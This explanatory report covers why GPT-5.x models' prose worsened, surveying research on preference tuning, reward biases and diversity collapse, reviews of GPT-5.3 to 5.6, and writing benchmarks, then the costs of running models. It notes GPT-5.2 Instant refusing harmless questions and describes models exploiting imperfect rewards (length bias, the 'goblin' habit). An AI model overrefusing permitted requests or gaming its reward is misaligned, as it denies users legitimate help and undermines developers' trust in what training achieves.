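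Friedman cites no experiment. He also claims that the large AI companies would always put code ahead of style if they had to choose, which is close to what Altman said. But if Friedman is right about the rewards, improving models' code will keep making their prose somewhat worse.

OpenAI has not published what went wrong in GPT-5.2. The evidence comes from experiments on other models, mostly small open ones, so it can show which causes are plausible but not which of them affected GPT-5.2.

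### Prose has no answer key

No program can check whether a paragraph reads well. Human judges are the best substitute, but *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that they are slow and expensive and often disagree, so prose gets a weaker training signal than code and mathematics.

That alone doesn't mean that training on mathematics harms prose. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on conversation by training copies of the same small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, ordinary chat requests, or half of each. The reward came either from a checker that assessed only the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response.

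| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

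The AlpacaEval figure is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Training on mathematics with a checker raised it from 4.3% to 29.9%, so the training did not harm conversation here. Some of that gain probably came from the base model learning to answer requests at all. A finished assistant that already wrote well would have more room to get worse.

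However, replacing half of the chat-only copy's prompts with mathematics lowered its score from 61.2% to 54.0% under the same reward model. Conversation got worse because it received a smaller share of the training, which resembles Altman's explanation on a small scale. Yin and colleagues also found that conversation kept improving as they added more chat prompts.

Only one comparison resembles Friedman's mechanism. When the researchers kept the prompts the same but scored the mathematics half with a checker, the conversation score dropped from 54.0% to 46.5%. On Arena-Hard, a second test of conversation, the two versions scored almost the same, at 76.6% and 76.3%. Both tests measure overall answer quality and provide little information about style.

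### What raters and AI judges prefer

Preference tuning does reach prose, but people's rankings have biases of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a preference for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public collection in which raters had given both responses in a pair the same mark for correctness. Then they used a base model to calculate how predictable each response was, and fitted the raters' scores for helpfulness to

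r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε.

Here r is the score for answer y to request x, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and ε is noise. If raters didn't care how predictable a text was, α would be zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters gave higher scores to more typical text. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear text may also be more predictable, so part of what the researchers call bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

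Raters' backgrounds matter too. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American creative writing programs and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Two groups of readers, 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online, then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

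The trained writers judged the AI passage better written only about 27% of the time, while the general readers did so about 57% of the time. (These percentages follow from the study's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are the squares of the odds of choosing the AI passage.) The general readers barely agreed with one another. If a developer trained a model on rankings from similar readers, the rankings would be noisy and would push the model toward prose that trained writers reject.

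AI judges are cheaper than either group and have similar faults. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ready-made judges consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, and warned that training on their scores would teach a model to write worse. It also described a bias toward long answers as a classic result of training too hard on an imperfect reward. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of a large set of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and AI judges matched these ratings less well where people's tastes differed.

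Formatting has a similar influence. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that the style of an answer can sway votes and is hard to separate from users' actual preferences. A model trained on such votes can learn to use headings and bullet points where two plain sentences would do.

Better instructions for judges might help. The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, describes a writing evaluator at the data company Scale AI who had to assess tone by counting exclamation marks and grade fan fiction for "factuality". Sun argues that the lack of a checkable answer may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. She cites a 2023 study in which literary agents, professors and writing students drew up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether plot turns are both surprising and appropriate. Experts and AI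 judges both agreed closely when they applied the criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that automatically generated criteria still undervalued expert writing, so who writes the criteria may matter a great deal.

### How one phrasing comes to dominate

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model because training amplifies it. In the usual form of preference tuning, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

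E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's own answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the probabilities move apart. The number β sets how much drift costs. The best solution is

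π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

so each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Now suppose that several answers are equally good and that raters slightly prefer the more typical ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Putting their reward into the solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Training raises every probability to the power γ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, a shop might ask a model for the first line of an email about a late delivery. The starting model uses five equally good phrasings. The table shows the result for two values of β, with α set to 0.6.

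| First line | Starting model | β = 0.3 (γ = 3) | β = 0.1 (γ = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are writing to let you know that your delivery is delayed." | 30% | 49% | 74% |
| "Your delivery will arrive later than planned." | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| "Bad news about your order: it's running late." | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| "Your parcel won't make it by Friday." | 15% | 6% | 0.6% |
| "Friday's delivery is now Monday's. Sorry." | 10% | 2% | 0.03% |

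The share of emails that open with the first line rises from slightly less than a third to three quarters, though that line is no better than the others. The chance that two emails open in the same way rises from about 23% to 60%. A real model selects among options like these throughout a text, and a reader who sees many of its answers will notice the same few habits. Developers use different values of β and different reward scales, so the size of the effect here is only an illustration.

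*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that if training has no penalty and one text has the highest reward, the best solution gives that text all the probability.

The same formula counts against the simplest version of Friedman's claim. A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so the factor e^(r/β) is the same for all of them. If all five emails passed, they would keep their proportions of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10.

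Real training doesn't reach that ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a real model may be unable to reproduce the ideal mixture of correct answers exactly. When β is small, training favors whichever version of the model passes more often, even if that version produces only a few kinds of answer. Developers of reasoning models often leave out the penalty, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. The checker doesn't score style, so nothing in that stage keeps the style stable, and it may drift in any direction.

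### Where in training the variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much the variety of a model's answers narrows at each stage of training after the base model. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute had released a copy of the model from each stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

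| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no instruction or preference tuning) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from instruction tuning. Think learned from sample answers written by just two other AI models. Instruct's samples came from a wider range of sources, and it lost less at that stage. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all their variety. The one trained on code kept 88%, and the one trained on following instructions kept 99%. Friedman would expect that order, but the effect of code is small compared with that of the other stages.

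On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about seven different stories, while Think's and Instruct's amounted to fewer than three. Yet an AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety in stories and won only about half their comparisons with it, so rewards for code and mathematics had made the stories neither better nor worse.

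Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems. The base model scored 45.4% for variety. The score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Both stages came before training on verifiable rewards.

Much of the variety is still there, however. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write five answers and state a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. On Tulu 3, this kept variety at around 30% at every stage of training. One model, when asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", opened three times with a woman called Elara vanishing from a shared bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a disc jockey's collapse. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*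 (2026) found that a simpler method, showing a model its previous story and asking for a different one, brought little improvement.

Some of the habits come from particular training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno on a model that kept writing about someone called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

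Different companies' models have similar habits. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

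In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticized the study for not measuring how similar people's answers would be. They found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8, simply because they responded to the same request. But when they asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

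The sameness across companies suggests a common cause, so one company's neglect of one release can't explain it. Training on code is unlikely to be that cause, since GPT-4o answers without reasoning first and predates OpenAI's heavy investment in reasoning models. Shared preferences among raters and training on other models' text are more likely causes.

Loss of variety better explains prose that users called robotic or colorless than it explains the complaint from developers at the town hall that GPT-5.2 was hard to read, since a model could write the same clear sentence every time. It matters most in fiction, where readers want some surprise. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gave 28 open models the beginnings of professional short stories. By one measure, the writers' next sentences were two to four times as surprising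 to the models as the sentences the models wrote themselves. A model's own choices will naturally be less surprising to it, but the gap remained on measures that allow for this, and it was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models than for base models.

### Working notes and forgotten skills

Training for reasoning could also affect prose through the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the reasoning text can become terse or odd without penalty. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning texts became steadily more uniform in wording, logic and meaning during this kind of training. The same parameters produce the reasoning text and the answer, so the style of the reasoning could spread to the answer. That would fit the user's complaint that GPT-5.2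 broke off mid-sentence to write that it was checking something.

No published experiment seems to have measured such leakage. Karouzos and colleagues switched off Olmo 3 Think's reasoning and found that its answers stayed almost as uniform, though its stories became slightly more varied. This doesn't rule out leakage, since the training might have permanently changed the style of the answers.

Reasoning can also help writing. *R2-Write* (2026) compared open models with and without reasoning and found that it improved their scores on two writing tests, though much less than on mathematics.

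Another possible cause is forgetting, in which training for a new skill overwrites an old one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning that used a simple reward for success. They then retested the model on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge and code. Both methods reached the same level on the new task, but reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while instruction tuning lowered them much more.

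How much the model forgot depended closely on how far it had drifted, measured by the same KL divergence used in the penalty. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less drift because it only strengthens answers that the model already gives. This makes it less likely that rewards for code simply erase a model's ability to write. But none of the six tests measured prose quality, and models could drift further in commercial training runs, which are much longer.

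### The limits of the pretrained model

Some of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 may also come from pretraining. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai et al., 2025) tested how much the base model matters for long texts. The study trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for suitable length, writing quality (based on human preferences) and format (including a penalty for repetition). In a second version, the model planned its text before writing. In a third, the base model first received another 30 billion tokens of pretraining, mainly on books, reports and academic papers.

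| Version | WritingBench (out of 10) | Arena-Write rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.04 | 668 |
| With planning | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| With planning and further pretraining | 8.69 | 1,447 |

The final version scored higher than much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to spoil prose if the reward covers it. The better base helped far less with instruction tuning instead of reinforcement learning, raising the Arena-Write rating only from 964 to 971.

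These ratings may overstate how well the method works. The Arena-Write judge is the same model that the researchers used to build their reward for writing quality, so both may favor the same kind of writing. Human judges also preferred LongWriter-Zero to two strong competitors, but they declared more ties. LongWriter-Zero was weakest in literature and art, where DeepSeek-R1 outperformed it.

GPT-4.5's much higher price suggests that it was larger than GPT-5.2, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5 a newly pretrained base. Larger models don't necessarily write better prose. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* found that stories became more generic as models grew and went through more post-training.

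### Lambert's account

Nathan Lambert, who has helped train the Olmo models, also calls the problem structural in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, but he means something different from Friedman. He blames "how we train these models and the markets they're designed to serve", and doesn't claim that rewards for code damage style.

Several of Lambert's reasons for models' weak prose concern preference tuning. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and style tends to get less weight because it is hard to measure. They also average the preferences of many users who disagree about good writing, which removes quirks. Raters are often paid per item, so they have a reason to pass over rich text that takes longer to read. Training also picks up easier signals, such as length and flattery. Companies also teach their models to be neutral on sensitive subjects,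 while Lambert thinks the best writing expresses a clear opinion.

He believes that a company could train a model to be a great writer, but only by redesigning post-training from start to finish, and he sees little commercial reason to do so. No company, he writes, is ready to give up skill at mathematics and code for slightly better prose. Agents also produce a growing amount of text that nobody will read, and he wouldn't want literary prose for most of his own uses. By his account, GPT-4.5 had only light post-training and wrote slightly better prose, but it was too slow and expensive to keep. When a model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wins praise for creative writing, he credits careful work on its data or training.

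Lambert and Altman both say that writing lost out to other aims. Lambert's explanation gives less reason for optimism about the remedy, because more of the usual preference tuning would leave the same raters, averages and shortcuts in place.

### How easily training can restore style

In the second part of their experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave GPT-4o additional training on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. The trained writers, who had strongly preferred human passages, now chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time, and the general readers chose it 70% of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones, partly because the new ones contained fewer clichés. Training a model and producing a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

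Language models therefore don't have to write in the usual AI style, and removing it can be cheap. But the experiment tested only short literary passages, and a model that imitates one novelist can't replace a general assistant. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that tuning a model this way could weaken its other skills.

Two other studies tried to improve reasoning or word skills and then tested the effect on writing. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained three small models on a word puzzle with checkable answers. All three became better at writing stories and understanding metaphors, although the two smallest used a narrower vocabulary on a separate test of word association. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) found that its method for improving reasoning largely preserved creative writing scores. That result is weaker because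 the scores came from an AI grader, and Surge AI found that AI graders and expert writers agreed poorly on this kind of test.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were already some evidence that strong technical skills and good prose can go together. Friedman's claim that rewards for code flatten style therefore has little experimental support as a general rule. A modest effect is still possible, because Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on eight processors, and a loss too small to detect at that scale could become noticeable in a much longer run.

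Altman's explanation fits the evidence better, as long as "effort" means more than additional training of the same kind. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a preference for typical text narrows a model's prose further as the penalty for drift gets weaker. A company that trained its model harder on the same rankings could make the model's writing more uniform, so better prose also depends on finding better judges.

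## Writing in GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, March to August 2026

Altman said in January 2026 that later versions of GPT-5.x would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released the next ChatGPT model five weeks later, on 3 March, and had reached GPT-5.6 by the summer. The company doesn't seem to have published a comparison of any of these models' prose with GPT-4.5's, so readers have to rely on reviews and outside tests to judge whether the writing improved as he hoped.

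### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) is mostly about the model's manner. OpenAI conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused harmless questions, could sound preachy, and had a tone that users might find "cringe", with phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply opens with a long explanation of what it won't calculate, while GPT-5.3 Instant's reply immediately offers help and requests details of the bow and arrow. The change is mainly in what the model will help with, though cutting a page of caveats also makes an answer easier to read.

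In another, less convincing example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they aren't broken. OpenAI praised GPT-5.3 Instant for leaving this out, but the new model's first sentence offers much the same reassurance. Its answer also has nine numbered sections, up from six. An analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) expected shorter responses to save OpenAI money, but this example doesn't support that.

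OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.3 Instant was better at fiction and other expressive writing. Its evidence was two short poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work. In GPT-5.2 Instant's poem, streets "seem to lean in" and hands tremble from "the tenderness of leaving". GPT-5.3 Instant's poem describes a stoop with a chipped blue rail and a bag that has carried births, apologies and court summonses. OpenAI judged that the new poem was more specific and explained its emotion less.

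That description is fair, but OpenAI chose the example. The new poem is also about 50% longer, though the user asked for a short one, and it ends with a mailbox emoji.

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or too literal in some languages, including Japanese and Korean. On social media, some users liked the directness and others still wanted GPT-4o back, according to SiliconANGLE.

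### GPT-5.4 and the goblins

GPT-5.4 followed two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. People who used ChatGPT's Thinking model therefore went straight from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI said it had concentrated on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. All three were already priorities for GPT-5.2.

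Early opinions of GPT-5.4's prose were unenthusiastic. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, Mowshowitz recommended trying the model but hadn't noticed much personality and enjoyed Claude Opus 4.6 more. *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks and missed a question* summarizes one tester's blind comparisons, in which GPT-5.4 built the better statistical model but lost to Claude Opus 4.6 on writing, a result the summary calls "Not close".

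GPT-5.4 also put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, as OpenAI's models had done since GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to its source. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1's launch, and OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

Many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from an optional personality called "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them.

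The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model had the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress it.

This is a rare case in which OpenAI has published the cause of a fault in its models' prose. A reward for style caused the fault, rather than training on code or neglect of writing. The case shows that extra work on style can make prose worse when nobody checks what the reward favors.

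### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), says the gains are largest in coding, computer use, office work and early scientific research. It also promises better documents and more concise answers, but the early testers it quotes mostly praise the model's engineering and data analysis.

The media and software company Every, which tried GPT-5.5 before release, was more interested in its prose. According to Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), GPT-5.5 came from a new pretraining run, while GPT-5.4 used the same one as earlier GPT-5.x models. Every's reviewers called GPT-5.5 better at writing than any OpenAI model they had used "since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o".

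That phrase ranks GPT-5.5 above GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, but leaves unclear whether it was better than GPT-4.5, as good, or slightly worse. It also groups GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, although many of the people who missed GPT-4o missed its warmth rather than its prose.

Katie Parrott, a staff writer at Every, moved her daily work back to ChatGPT after almost a year of not using it for writing. She found GPT-5.5's drafts easier to revise than Claude Opus 4.7's because the ideas followed one another more cleanly. She still noticed "some AI smell" in overly smooth transitions and overused constructions, and she thought Claude could frame a point more sharply. Her colleague Mike Taylor trusted GPT-5.5 for ordinary consulting documents but preferred Claude for sharp copy.

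Parrott's return is better evidence than a first impression, because she writes for a living and was willing to change her habits. But she knew which model she was using, and Every isn't a fully independent reviewer, since OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, praising the model.

GPT-5.5 also scored highest on Every's test of rewriting badly organised code, with 62.5 against the low 30s for Claude Opus 4.7. The OpenAI model whose prose won Parrott back was therefore also the best model at engineering that Every had tested, which is evidence against the claim that improving code now requires sacrificing prose.

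Long fiction remained weak. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked GPT-5.5 to invent a tabletop role-playing game, and it produced an illustrated book of 101 pages. He wrote in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* that the setting was interesting and novel but the prose was not. The metaphors were strange ("weather and architecture are the same argument at different speeds"), every character spoke in the same clipped way, and ideas grew complicated without a satisfying result. One character was called Mara, a name he was tired of seeing in AI fiction.

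Mollick complained that an ornate sentence is "cool once" but a whole book of them is exhausting. A test using short passages would miss this. He concluded that "the fiction is still flat", but said that every generation of models had struggled with long fiction, so he wasn't describing a decline since GPT-4.5.

Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-5.5 Review*, complained that the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro kept writing one sentence per line, and that he couldn't find a prompt that reliably stopped it. He called this one of the biggest regressions for him. Once, when he was drafting a document for someone else, the model included his private reasons for the wording in the document. As with GPT-5.2, opinions of GPT-5.5's writing depended on the version.

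Most ChatGPT users first used GPT-5.5 as GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default on 5 May. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised tighter answers with less formatting and fewer gratuitous emojis. One of its examples could easily illustrate a complaint about GPT-5.2. Asked to check some algebra, the model first says the work is correct, then writes "wait, actually this reveals a mistake" and solves the problem again. The model does find the error, and OpenAI presented this as a strength, but a student would still have to read the wrong verdict first.

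OpenAI's later measurements don't support the claim of tighter answers either. The August system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that on HealthBench, a set of health questions, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 1,922 characters, compared with 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant. On a version for clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 21% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's. These are averages on one subject, and a longer answer can be better organised.

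### GPT-5.6 and the August complaints

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, emphasizing coding and biology, and released it generally on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported rave reviews from testers, some of whom thought Anthropic's Claude Fable was more intelligent but GPT-5.6 was more reliable for regular tasks. Pietro Schirano, head of the design company MagicPath, called it "genuinely creative" after months of testing.

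Shumer (2026) was less impressed with GPT-5.6 on ambitious creative work, writing in *My GPT-5.6 Review* that it needed far more steering than Claude Fable and still produced worse results. His examples are a virtual Manhattan, a demolition game and other 3D projects, so the review offers little evidence about prose. Schirano's remark doesn't mention prose either.

OpenAI returned to readability on 6 August, when it retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promises more direct answers, less formatting and the same tone whether or not the model reasons first. In its example, a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answers with a bulleted forecast and a long paragraph about mist. GPT-5.6 Sol answers yes, warns of a headwind and suggests a light layer.

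This time the measurements support the claim, at least for ordinary questions. Sol's HealthBench answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but answers for clinicians became 4% longer. OpenAI reported a higher HealthBench score for the shorter answers even before adjusting for length. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose answers were similar in length.

Later that month, users of several companies' models were complaining about wordy prose. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected a week of posts from Reddit. One person said a model would spend half its response "writing poetry" while only one point in six was relevant. Complaints were most concentrated on Claude Opus 5, whose dense style some users called "Claudish". Another user found both Claude and GPT nearly unusable for the same reason. Gemini's critics also mentioned grammatical errors and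 invented numbers.

The posts are weak evidence of a general decline. They come from a site devoted to AI's downsides, which warned that it is hard to prove models are getting worse and included users who disagreed. But the posts suggest that other companies' models also produced unreadable prose, and that a company could have this problem without making the choices Altman described in January.

### What the writing tests measured

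The best test covering these models is Hemingway-bench, the blind comparison by professional writers. Besides an overall score, the judges rate each answer on eight qualities, which include coherence, humor, wordiness and whether the model grasped what the user meant but didn't say. Surge AI's August 2026 edition has these ratings, from which the last column is calculated:

| Model | Rating | Range | Expected wins against GPT-5.2 Chat |
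|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,118 | 1,097 to 1,139 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,061 | 1,040 to 1,082 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,054 | 1,030 to 1,078 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,038 | 1,020 to 1,055 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,015 | 995 to 1,035 | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 991 | 975 to 1,007 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 980 | 964 to 997 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 955 | 930 to 980 | 45% |

GPT-5.4 was at most a small improvement on GPT-5.2, since their ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 was clearly better, which matches Parrott's experience. GPT-5.6 Sol rates higher than GPT-5.5, but their ranges overlap. Surge AI probably tested the version of Sol from before the August retuning, because OpenAI offered the retuned one only in ChatGPT.

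Some of GPT-5.5's 58-point gain over GPT-5.4 could come from reasoning before writing rather than from the new pretraining run. Surge AI's labels indicate that it ran the models at their default settings. According to Every, GPT-5.4 did not reason by default, while GPT-5.5 reasoned at a medium level.

GPT-5.6 Sol only matched Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released eight months earlier, and Claude Fable 5 would be expected to beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 58% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5, the target of the August complaints, rated 1,055, higher than Claude Opus 4.5. Either the people complaining on Reddit had different tastes from Surge AI's writers, or the problem shows up mainly in long working sessions, which the test doesn't include.

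Tests with AI judges rank the models differently. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* in May that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning level came second of 25 models on Lech Mazur's story-writing test, which is judged by language models. Surge AI's writers put GPT-5.4 joint 26th of 35. The different reasoning levels may explain part of the gap, but AI judges also have known weaknesses.

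EQ-Bench's creative writing test illustrates these weaknesses. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes a test in which each model answers 32 prompts three times, and an AI judge marks the answers against a list of criteria and compares them in pairs. Surge AI published the AI judge's marks for the metaphor-laden story that Surge's own human judges had rejected in favor of a plainer one. The AI judge gives plus signs to the better story on each criterion.

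The AI judge gave the plainer story three plus signs because the first was too wordy and too poetic. But it gave the first story 28 plus signs on seven other criteria, including coherence and following instructions. The human expert had found that story barely coherent and complained that it wasn't really about the requested subject. A reader worn out by metaphors in the first paragraph won't give the story credit for its atmosphere, but a judge that adds up separate criteria can reward the same metaphors several times.

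The judge can also reward qualities that don't suit the occasion. For the venting mother's text message, it preferred the formal letter that the human judge had rejected, and praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which suit an essay better than a text message.

NC Bench, a set of tests related to the novel-writing program Novelcrafter, counts faults such as clichés, overused AI vocabulary and weak dialogue tags. NC Bench's *AI-isms* ranks GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 near the top of 118 models. When given detailed writing rules, GPT-5.4 scored 90.98% on the broader test of bad habits and GPT-5.5 scored 89.61%, according to NC Bench's *GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.5*.

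By this count GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4, but expert readers thought it was clearly better. Counting is consistent and takes little work, and it can detect a habit such as the goblins once someone has added it to the list. It can't detect a new habit or show whether a text has any substance. A page can have none of the listed faults and still be dull, which was roughly what people had said about GPT-5.2.

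### Judged against GPT-4.5

These tests don't show whether OpenAI kept the promise, because Surge AI's list doesn't include GPT-4.5. Altman accepted in January that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5, and the complaint was about ChatGPT. If he was right, GPT-4.5 should rate above GPT-5.2's chat version. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-4.5 would then be less than 70 points, and professional writers would be expected to prefer Sol in fewer than 60% of comparisons.

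GPT-4.5 might still be ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is if the same writers would have preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2's chat version more than 60% of the time. That is quite possible, since OpenAI's own testers had preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o by about that margin. The 60% threshold is approximate because each rating is uncertain by about 20 points.

The outcome looks somewhat better if good writing means clear thought, as Altman defined it. Parrott's cleaner drafts and Sol's shorter answers are improvements of that kind, and they came in GPT-5.x versions, as Altman had said they would. By August 2026 OpenAI had fixed much of what was wrong with GPT-5.2's prose. Its newer models may have matched or passed GPT-4.5, but the evidence doesn't support calling them "much better at writing than 4.5".

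## How the cost of running a model is cut

OpenAI was also making its models cheaper to run while it worked on their prose. The hundredfold saving that Altman forecast would probably have to come from several smaller savings that multiply together. Some methods reduce the cost of each token, and others do the same work with a smaller model or fewer tokens.

### Memory traffic and shared work

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do a little arithmetic with each one. Reading them usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time one chip needs to produce the next token for each of *b* users:

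time = max(p·N / B, 2·N·b / C).

N is the number of parameters and p is the size of each in bytes. B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the reading time and the second is the arithmetic time. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

To generate one token with a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, Nvidia's H100 chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters and about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user. The chip can use each parameter for many users once it has read it, so it could serve about 300 people in the same 21 milliseconds. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $11.80 with one user and 4 cents with 300.

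A batch is a group of requests that a chip processes together. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measured how batching affects the speed of a model's final layer, which scores the possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the layer took 203 microseconds per token for a single request and 3.9 for a batch of 64, about 52 times less.

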